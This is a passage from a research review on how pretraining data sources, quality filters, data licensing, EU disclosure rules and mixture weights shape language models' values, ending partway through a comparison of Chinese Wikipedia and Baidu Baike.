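The first two rows add up to 15.0% under DCLM and 5.6% under FineWeb-Edu. Reddit's share under DCLM is only about half a percent, so most of this discussion comes from other sites. A developer's choice between the two filters therefore greatly affects how much conversation a model is trained on, but has much less effect on how much of that conversation comes from any one platform.

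### Whose writing the filters remove

A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia or the news may remove the writing of people who write differently. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They scored the articles with the rebuilt GPT-3 filter and compared each newspaper's average score with data on the school and its surroundings.

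Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor has a modest effect. An average score rises by about one percentage point if the urban share of the county's population is 14 points higher, if the share of local adults with a degree is 17 points higher, or if homes cost twice as much. But the effects add up to a predicted score about 8 points higher for a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000 than for an otherwise similar school in a half-rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

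An article's subject matters more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Part of this gap is probably because the filter's examples of good text included OpenWebText, which covers American politics heavily. If so, the interests of Reddit users who voted on links affected the scores of school newspapers that had no connection with Reddit.

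The filter's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the question students answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

A page's chance of being kept also varies with its owner's occupation. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owners' descriptions of themselves. They then scored another page from each site with ten filters. If scores were unrelated to occupation, keeping the top 10% of pages would keep about 10% from every occupation. At that cutoff, a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages. When the researchers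 instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, the same filter removed 31% of home inspectors' pages and 26% of realtors' pages.

A filter trained on Wikipedia favoured different groups. It kept about a third of the pages by sopranos and conductors, while the lowest-scoring 10% of pages included about a fifth of those by wedding planners, dental assistants and people who called themselves "momma". Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower under both filters. Pages by individuals generally scored higher than pages by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

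The most direct evidence on dialect comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that a classifier had labelled as African American English or White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, even though Wikipedia is written in formal, White-aligned English.

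The labels are a serious weakness in this test. Three native speakers checked a sample of the labelled pages in C4. Even where the classifier was at least 90% confident, they found features of African American English in only 23% of the texts. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used pages from another corpus, each labelled by the classifier with at least 80% confidence, so some of the low scores may have been for junk pages that any reasonable filter would remove.

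Filters can also change who appears in the text as a subject. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified about 128,000 mentions of people in each of five samples of Common Crawl and counted how many each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
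| Trained on WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

"Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and some ethnic minorities in Western countries. The word list removed proportionally more mentions of women, consistent with the uneven effects of C4's blocklist. The filters based on Wikipedia and WebText removed proportionally more mentions of men. After the WebText filter, women's share of the mentions would rise from about 21% to 25%, even though Reddit's members are mostly male. A platform's demographics are therefore a poor guide to what a filter trained on its links will remove. However, the study covers only people with Wikipedia pages and does not examine who wrote the text.

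### The case for these filters

Developers use these filters because the resulting models do better on tests. Two of the research groups trained models of about a billion parameters on roughly 30 billion tokens, changing only how they selected the text. These are the average scores:

| Selection method | Wettig and colleagues, 9 tests | Shum and colleagues, 15 tests |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 37.2 |
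| Similarity to Wikipedia (as in CCNet) | not tested | 37.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 38.7 |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 38.8 |
| PreSelect | not tested | 40.3 |

Filtering also saves money. On seven of the tests, a model that Shum and colleagues trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by PreSelect averaged 33.4, while one trained on 300 billion unfiltered tokens averaged 31.3. The filtered data thus produced a better model with a tenth of the compute. A developer who gave up filtering to keep more voices in the corpus would have to spend more on training or accept a weaker model.

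That trade-off depends on the tests, though. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, from 30.3 to 34.3, but lowered them on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, from 57.5 to 56.0. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "quality" depends on which tests a developer wants to do well on. *CuraWeb*, which selected for variety as well as quality, reports an average gain of 1.8% over corpora such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

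Developers can also get much of the benefit without scoring individual pages. Wettig and colleagues adjusted only the proportions of topics and kinds of page, chose pages at random within each group, and reached an average test score of 54.6, slightly above that of FineWeb-Edu's filter. Adding the same adjustment to either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's filter raised the average to about 56. Developers can therefore reach similar scores with quite different training text. The two filters' own average scores differ by less than one point, but DCLM's increased the share of text about politics from 7.9% to 12.4%, while FineWeb-Edu's increased it only to 8.5%. FineWeb-Edu's filter also cut text about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% to 1.3%, while DCLM's cut it only to 4.4%.

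## What is known about the data behind commercial models

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the other leading developers do not publish the text used to train their commercial models, so outside researchers cannot count the sites it came from. They rely instead on licence agreements, court filings, remarks by executives and, since 2025, the training data summaries that European Union law requires. Few of these sources show how much text came from any one site.

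### Was Reddit a third of a training set?

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in a June 2026 podcast interview that Reddit made up about a third of the training set described in OpenAI's "last public research paper", the trade site PPC Land reported. He said the paper dated from the GPT-2 or GPT-3 stage and that AI companies do not tell Reddit how much of its text they use.

The claim fits neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3. Pages that Reddit users had linked to made up all of GPT-2's training text, and the equivalent share for GPT-3 would be 22%. These figures don't include Reddit's own discussions.

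Some of Reddit's own text may have entered GPT-3 through Common Crawl, which supplied 60% of the training mix. Reddit supplied at most 0.06% of the text in the random sample of Common Crawl that Shum and colleagues used. Even if GPT-3's quality filter had raised that share tenfold, Reddit's own text would have been less than 0.4% of the mix. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI used different crawls, but it would have to be about 90 times too low for Huffman to be right.

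The difference matters for model values because only the discussions show how Reddit users argue, joke and give advice. One of the interviewers, Ben Smith, concluded that "the language of LLMs is largely the language of Reddit", but that does not follow from either model's training mix. Reddit sells its data, so it benefits if buyers believe a high figure. Later OpenAI models may well have used more of Reddit's own text, but OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown for them.

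### What the licences pay for

Reddit announced a licence with Google in February 2024, the day it filed to go public. According to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), Google pays $60 million a year and gets new posts in real time. OpenAI signed a similar deal in May 2024 for an estimated $70 million a year. PPC Land puts Reddit's data licensing revenue at $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, about 5% of its total revenue. Google and OpenAI probably account for most of that licensing revenue, since their deals would together bring in about $32 million a quarter.

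The prices are weak evidence about training, because the same contract can cover other uses. Google and OpenAI may mainly want fresh posts to show in search results and chatbot answers. Reddit seems to expect this. According to a Bloomberg report cited by CJR, the company wants to be paid more as its posts become more important to AI answers.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, is similarly vague. Asked on the form whether it has concluded commercial licences with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no". It explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public material such as archives, or both, and that it does not seek partnerships solely to get publicly available data.

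Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under its free licence, but the foundation behind it charges for fast and convenient delivery through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google became one of the service's first customers in 2022. News publishers sell both delivery and permission to use their articles. News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024, in a deal that its own Wall Street Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times signed with Amazon a year later, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, and the deal explicitly allows Amazon to train models on the newspaper's articles.

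The text that Reddit licenses is also changing. Huffman said in the podcast that the most common AI-generated filler on Reddit comes from ordinary users who have a chatbot write their posts. Reddit allows this and relies on readers to downvote bad posts. If newer models sound like Reddit users, part of the reason may be that some of those users post text written by chatbots.

### Lawsuits over scraping

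Reddit has sued companies that it says took its text without a licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped. The five claims include breach of Reddit's user agreement and interference with its servers, but not copyright infringement.

Anthropic moved Reddit's scraping lawsuit to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson rejected that argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The distinction matters because fair use, a defence that has helped AI companies in disputes over books, applies to copyright claims but not to contract claims.

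Thompson's order decided only which court should hear the case. Its statement that the user agreement binds Anthropic reads like a finding of fact, but as Rijo points out, the order's account of events rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

Even if Reddit's allegations against Anthropic are true, they reveal little about Claude's training data. If Anthropic collected a 1,000-token page on each of 100,000 visits, the total would be 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. OpenAI reports using a larger corpus than that for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic could also have collected far more before the period in dispute, or got Reddit text from Common Crawl. Reddit's lawyers may eventually obtain internal records that settle the matter, but such records often stay confidential.

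In October 2025 Reddit also sued several scraping companies and Perplexity, whose chatbot uses web searches to answer questions. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan has let most of the case proceed. It describes the accusation as scraping Reddit's content and selling it to Perplexity to train AI models. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that he first thought the suit was a routine dispute over AI training data, but changed his mind after reading the complaint.

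### Sites that block crawlers

In July 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file, and Google became the only search engine that could index recent posts. In August 2025 Reddit also stopped the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from copying most of its pages, so that AI companies could not scrape the archived copies instead. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes a further step, showing posts only to logged-in users, and compares it with what other social networks have already done.

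Losing Reddit would barely change the overall mix of a general web corpus, since it supplies only about half a percent of the text even after DCLM's filter, which favours it. The effect would be much larger if thousands of smaller forums also restricted access, because discussion sites as a whole make up about 15% of the pages that filter keeps.

Blocking also works slowly, because old copies remain available. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's crawled data was collected between roughly March 2013 and May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earliest pages presumably came from someone else's archive. A block can still affect some archived text. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply sites' current instructions for GPTBot, its crawler, to public datasets as well, where those instructions are available.

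The larger change may be in who can get the text. Google and OpenAI can get new Reddit posts through their contracts, while a developer without a licence has to use old copies, do without or ignore the block. Universities are a partial exception, since Huffman says that Reddit still supplies them with data. Site owners also restrict OpenAI's crawlers much more often than those of other developers. Models from different companies could therefore end up relying on different platforms, even if their developers would have chosen the same ones.

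Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies have backed a standard, Really Simple Licensing, that would let any site set terms and prices for AI developers. CJR reported that no major AI company had committed to honouring it as of October 2025.

### The European Union's required summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

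Developers have to fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For pages they have crawled, they must give the crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of content and the most relevant web domains. The document is unclear about how to report the domains. Its main text calls for a summary "in a summarised narrative form", while a footnote says that the form requires a list of the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement soon after the form came out.

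C4 has 15.7 million web domains, so a full list for a crawl of similar breadth could contain almost 1.6 million names. The form combines subdomains, so it would count all blogs hosted under wordpress.com as one site, which would avoid a weakness of the C4 rankings.

Even a complete list would leave out most of what a study of concentration needs. Under the European Commission's notice, developers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources, so a reader could learn that reddit.com was in the top 10% but not whether it supplied 0.01% of the text or 10%. The list also covers only pages crawled by the developer or someone acting for it. Developers report pages from Common Crawl in another part of the form, where they name the dataset but not the sites in it.

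Few developers complied at first. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three work, now keeps a public tracker. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, days after enforcement began. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these gaps may be legitimate, because a developer can sometimes rely on an earlier model's summary for a model built from it.

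The tracker grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

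*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a method for grading how well developers fill in the form that summarises their training content. The grading involves judgement and includes separate checks for a list of domains and for the geographic, linguistic and demographic characteristics of the crawled text. The demographic check is especially relevant to model values because a platform's users may differ greatly from the general population.

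The summaries are weakest on which domains developers crawled. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Anthropic's summaries listed no domains, even though Reddit was suing the company for crawling its site. Most developers also said they used Common Crawl but did not specify which of its many crawls, so outsiders cannot look up the pages.

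OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September 2026, is typical. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites". These categories would fit several of the largest sites in C4, including Google's patent site and Scribd. Reddit could be one of the community sites, but OpenAI does not say so in the summary. The summary lists Common Crawl as a source of text, as does OpenAI's earlier summary for GPT-5.5, and contains no information about the writers' demographics.

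According to the same document, the web is only part of the training data. OpenAI also used text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models. If a platform had influenced those models, some of that influence could pass to GPT-6 Astra through the text they generated, and counting the websites in the training data would not reveal it.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that full disclosure would reveal no trade secrets, because all the major developers start from much the same public web text and would publish nearly identical lists. This is plausible for the pages they collect, but such lists could hide differences in the text they finally use. Shum and colleagues found that two filters applied to the same pool can give Reddit very different shares. This is another reason to ask developers for each source's share as well as its name.

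Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August 2026 that the European Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and had contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored earlier informal questions.

### What a chatbot looks up

A chatbot can also use a site that was never in its training data. When it searches the web, software finds pages that seem relevant and adds text from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, often with links to the pages. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model. The EU form requires developers to report retrieved text only if the model learns from it.

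Kate Klonick and Renée DiResta argue in *Invisible Source Skew* (2026) that retrieval deserves more attention. Public debate has focused on what people add to the web, such as foreign propaganda and AI-generated filler. Klonick and DiResta are more concerned about which sources AI systems choose, which sources the systems can reach, and which data only certain companies can get. A reader can check the links in an answer but cannot see which pages the system passed over.

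The sources a chatbot cites can change quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reports figures from Promptwatch, which tracks the sites chatbots cite. Reddit received 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from 18 July to 7 August 2026. By 14 August its share had fallen below 1%, and it then averaged 0.52%, a drop of 86%. Over the same period, citations of Reddit fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in its AI Mode.

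Promptwatch suspects that ChatGPT began selecting sources differently but has not ruled out a fault in its own data collection. A problem at Reddit, such as a new block on crawlers, would not easily explain why the drop was so much larger in ChatGPT, unless the block affected OpenAI more than Google.

The August drop is a good reason not to treat citation counts as a sign of what a model was trained on, because a finished model's training data cannot change in a week. Citations also depend on what users ask. Many people ask chatbots which product to buy, a subject that Reddit users discuss at length. A single popular thread can also be cited thousands of times even if it appears only once in a corpus. Reddit's 3.83% share of citations was more than 60 times its share of the random Common Crawl sample. Text that the model learned during training normally gets no citation.

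Retrieval and training are not completely separate, because OpenAI may train models on ChatGPT conversations, depending on users' settings. A Reddit post that ChatGPT quotes in an answer could therefore end up in a later model's training data. Researchers testing a finished model's values can separate the two by turning off web search. Otherwise, the test may partly measure the opinions on the pages the model happened to find.

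## How a source's share of text becomes behaviour

Even if developers published each site's exact share of their training data, readers couldn't predict a model's answers from those shares alone. The usual theoretical approach is to treat the corpus as a mixture of sources and calculate what a perfectly trained model would predict. Under this approach, a site with half a percent of all the text could supply half of what a model learns about one kind of question.

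### The corpus as a mixture

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, describe training text as the result of two random choices. The training software first picks a source, choosing source i with probability w_i, and then picks a text from that source. The probability of drawing a particular text x is therefore

p(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x)

Here p_i(x) is the probability of drawing x from source i alone, and the weights w_i add up to one. If a developer upsamples a source, w_i is its share after upsampling.

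Training pushes a model towards this mixture because it reduces the model's average loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that texts with a certain beginning continue with "leave" 70% of the time and "stay" 30% of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives "leave" 70% and "stay" 30%, the loss falls to 0.61. If it gives "leave" 90%, the loss rises to 0.76, because "stay" still follows 30% of the time and the model gives it a probability of only 10%.

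The same is true of a whole corpus. If the corpus's probabilities are p and the model's are q, the model's average loss is H(p) + D(p‖q). The first term is the entropy of the corpus, which the model can't change. The second measures how far q is from p, and is zero only when the two are identical. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a model should converge to the true probabilities given enough data, a flexible enough network and effective training. Real models meet these conditions only approximately.

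### A source's weight depends on the question

A prompt is the beginning of a text, c, and the model has to predict the next token, y. The probability of y after c is p(c, y) / p(c). Writing both parts as mixtures gives

p(y | c) = Σ_i w_i p_i(c) p_i(y | c) / Σ_j w_j p_j(c)

This is a weighted average of what each source alone would predict. The weight of source i is

w_i p_i(c) / Σ_j w_j p_j(c)

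In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove that the predictor with the lowest possible loss weights each source according to its overall share and how common the context is in its text.

Take an invented site that holds 0.5% of all text and specialises in advice on personal conflicts:

| | The site | Everyone else |
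|---|---|---|
| Share of all text | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Part of their own text that is such advice | 20% | 0.1% |
| Such advice as a share of all text | 0.1% | 0.0995% |

The site supplies 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0995), or about 50%, of the advice. If the developer shows the model the site three times, the site's share rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.0995), or about 75%. A quality filter can have as large an effect, since DCLM's filter raised Reddit's share of the text about ninefold.

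The result depends heavily on how rare the advice is elsewhere. If such advice made up 1% of the text from all other sites, this site would supply only 9% of it. Family, friends and relationships, a much broader category, made up 4.8% of the pool that Wettig and colleagues sorted. The site would supply only about 2% of that category's text, even if all its advice fell within it. A small site can therefore dominate the text on a narrow kind of question, but not on a broad subject that thousands of other sites cover.

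### How closely models follow the formula

The clearest test uses artificial text. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences of 64 symbols from three families of source, without labelling which family had produced each sequence. After four tokens, their four-layer models had a loss within about 0.005 bits of that of an ideal predictor, which weights each family by how well it fits the sequence so far. Two layers were enough to come close when a source's structure was visible in the symbols, but models needed up to eight layers and more training when it was hidden. Web text has far more sources, and the boundaries between them are much less clear.

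Belenki and colleagues tried a simpler version on real text. They trained one model on each source, then averaged the models' predictions using the mixture's weights to estimate the loss of a model trained on the whole mixture. Adding these estimates to a linear regression raised the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of mixtures from 0.65 to 0.95. But they kept each source's weight the same in every context, and they predicted loss rather than opinions.

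Contradictory texts are a closer parallel to a clash of views. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), models learned from mathematical problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) assigned about 49% of the probability to the correct answers, close to their share of the text. When the errors were random, the correct answers got 59%. A community that applies one norm consistently might similarly influence a model in proportion to its share of the text, while scattered opinions have less influence than their share would suggest, although mathematical rules are only a rough stand-in for values.

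Other experiments show that a source's style, and whether other text agrees with it, also affect which claims a model adopts. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), models trained on contradictory texts in ten styles preferred the versions in formal styles, such as those of textbooks, newspapers and Wikipedia. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes models trained on claims from two invented news outlets, along with unlabelled examples that mostly agreed with one of them. The models gave that outlet's answers. Both experiments tested facts, but they suggest that a forum's claims could influence a model less than the forum's share of the text implies if they are written informally or the rest of the corpus contradicts them.

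### Cues in the prompt

The formula also implies that a question's wording can change the answer. Suppose that writers on the invented site recommend breaking off contact in 80% of conflicts, while everyone else does so in 30%. Suppose too that the site's slang is ten times as common there as in other advice, and that formal letters are ten times as rare. An ideal model would recommend breaking off contact with these probabilities:

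| Wording of the question | Site shown once | Site shown three times |
|---|---|---|
| Formal letter | 35% | 42% |
| No sign of any source | 55% | 68% |
| The site's slang | 75% | 78% |

Upsampling the site's text changes the model's answer most when the question has no sign of any source. Slang in the question already points to the site, so extra copies of the text add little.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory that a language model infers a hidden concept behind the prompt, such as the kind of document it comes from, and continues the text accordingly. The proof assumes a model that fits its training text exactly, and the experiments used artificial documents.

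*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model processed text in the voice of a character. The model gave the opening tokens much lower probabilities when its instructions called only for a helpful assistant than when they named the character. The gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens, which is consistent with the model inferring the speaker from the text.

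A model may therefore learn a platform's views and express them mainly when a prompt resembles that platform. Developers can encourage this by labelling the training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each page's web address before its text. Adding an address to a prompt could then steer how the trained model behaved. The addresses seem to help mainly by grouping pages from the same source, since meaningless codes could have the same effect in further tests.

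A model can also learn things from a page's origin that it can't learn from its topic. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with page URLs needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test results of one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for quality, topic or format brought no such gain. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained on artificial languages with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt, though not from a long one. Opinion surveys mostly consist of short questions, so they could miss some of a platform's influence on a model trained this way.

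### Repetition and scarcity

The formula counts a repeated page as if it were new text. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that this is roughly right for about four passes over a dataset, after which the returns diminish. The invented site, shown three times, is within that range. If the developer showed it thirty times, the formula would give it a weight of 97%, but its real weight would probably be lower because the later passes would teach the model less.

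Repetition also complicates small experiments, because a small dataset repeats more often as training gets longer. Zhou and colleagues looked for the best proportion of Wikipedia text to web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The best proportion in a run with one-sixteenth of the tokens differed from the best proportion in the full run by 85 percentage points. When they also shrank the datasets so that the Wikipedia text repeated as often as in the full run, the difference fell to 10 points. Small experiments on model values also need to match the full run's repetition.

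A small source may also have no measurable effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up 30% or less of the mix, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts. At 40%, it recalled about 80% of them. Longer training hardly helped, and a smaller model trained with a 20% share still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 passes over each biography.

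Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A model minimises its loss by storing whatever lowers it most per unit of capacity, so it stores nothing from a source until the source's facts appear often enough to compete with the rest of the web. In their experiments, the frequency needed to learn a fact fell in proportion to model size raised to the power of 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Dai and Zheng (2026) similarly argue in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* that sources share basic skills such as grammar but compete for the capacity to store their rare, specialised material. Upsampling one platform could therefore crowd out the rarest material from another.

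The thresholds that Gu and colleagues measured for facts may matter less for values. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that fact appears. Gu and colleagues got better results by discarding half of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often in training. An attitude that thousands of posts express is in effect one very common fact, so a model might learn it from a platform without memorizing any of the individual stories there. A view that only a few users express could still fall below the threshold.

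### Opinions that spread to other topics

In the formula, a source affects only the contexts in which its text is likely. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that opinions can spread beyond those contexts. They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

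On reworded versions of questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority more strongly than its share of the mixture would predict. On questions not covered in training, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Most of this shift occurred as one group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and it levelled off beyond that range.

The models still exaggerated the majority view when Liu and colleagues diluted the opinions with unrelated tasks. This fits the idea that a view's share of the text on a subject matters more than its share of all text. But when the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the mixture.

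Models could even learn opinions from text that expressed none. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer ordinary test questions, including mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the same leanings. The mixture formula explains this only if the answers contained subtle signs of which model had produced them. All of these results come from post-training on short, explicit answers, and pretraining on ordinary web pages may have weaker effects.

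### Laws that predict loss from source weights

Researchers know most about how source weights affect loss. Much as the developers of Olmo 3 did for test results, they fit a formula, called a mixing law, to models trained on different mixtures. Shukor and colleagues use this one for the loss on a chosen kind of text:

L = E + 1 / Σ C_i w_i^γ_i + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters except w_i are constants fitted to the results. Raising the weight of a useful source lowers the second term, but by less with each increase. A second version also lets the mixture affect how quickly the loss falls as the model and the training data grow.

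These laws are accurate. Shukor and colleagues fitted theirs to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error was about 0.3% on text from C4 and 1.2% or 2.5% on code from GitHub, depending on the version. A different law in *Aioli* (2024) accounted for 99% of the variation in loss across six sets of experiments.

But loss averages over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with anyone's opinions, so it does not measure values. Suppose that one token in a thousand reveals a stance, and that a change in the data mixture doubles the probability the model gives to each of those tokens. The average loss falls by only 0.0007. If the loss is around 2.5, a mixing law with an error of 0.3% is off by about ten times that amount, so it could be very accurate and still miss a large change in the model's opinions. Dai and Zheng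 note that even the link between loss and performance on ordinary tasks is not obvious.

### What each account predicts

The theory and experiments suggest three ways in which a platform's share could affect a model's values:

| Experiment | Proportional | Threshold | Cue-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more of the platform's text | Answers shift steadily with its share of text on the topic | No change at first, then a sharp one | The shift depends on how the prompt is worded |
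| Remove a small platform | Answers change where it supplied much of the text | No change if it was below the threshold | Answers change mainly in prompts that resemble it |
| Train a larger model on the same text | Little change | Smaller platforms begin to matter | Possibly larger differences between prompts |

The proportional and threshold accounts differ most at very small shares. In the invented example, a site that supplies 0.5% of all text has a weight of 50% on personal conflicts, and another 1% of all text adds only about 25 percentage points. Under the proportional account, the effect rises fastest at the smallest shares, where the threshold account predicts no effect. Comparing a model trained with a platform's text to one trained without it can't distinguish between the accounts. Doing so requires training models on several shares, some of them very small, as in an experiment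 that used varying amounts of text from 4chan.

Some evidence fits the proportional account. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the policy stances in one pretraining corpus, Dolma, and those of a base model. But the four pretraining corpora it examined had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so the model might have matched any of them almost as well.

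Cue-dependence can operate alongside either of the others, and it is the easiest to overlook. Researchers who ask only neutral survey questions may conclude that a platform had no effect, even though its views would appear in response to a casual post. If they imitate the platform's style, they may find a strong effect that ordinary users rarely see. Testing the base model with both kinds of prompt would avoid these mistakes, but a finished assistant must be tested separately because post-training in effect reweights the base model's possible answers.

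## Comparing censored and uncensored sources

If publishing rules affect what models learn, the effect should be easiest to find where the rules are strictest. China's government scripts, reviews and blocks text on a far larger scale than any commercial platform. Researchers can compare text it controls closely with less controlled text in the same language.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, the online encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. Wikipedia's editors can stay anonymous and their changes appear at once, while Baidu Baike's editors must register under their real names and every edit is reviewed before publication. Baidu Baike's editors may cite only government outlets on subjects such as national leaders and the military. The site had no page on the "June 4th Incident",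 the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, and returned an error when the researchers tried to create one on the "June Fourth Movement". China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since May 2015, and by 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries.

Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technique in which software represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They took embeddings that other researchers had trained with the same algorithm on each encyclopedia. To see whether a word such as "election" had good or bad associations, they calculated

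s = (average similarity to positive words) − (average similarity to negative words)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. They averaged *s* over groups of related words and expressed the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They used two sets of positive and negative words, one from party propaganda, which associates China's system with stability and prosperity and Western democracy with chaos and decline, and one from a general dictionary of evaluative words.

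In this table, a minus sign means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia. Brackets mark results that did not significantly support the researchers' prediction.

| Concept | Propaganda words | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | (0.06) |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
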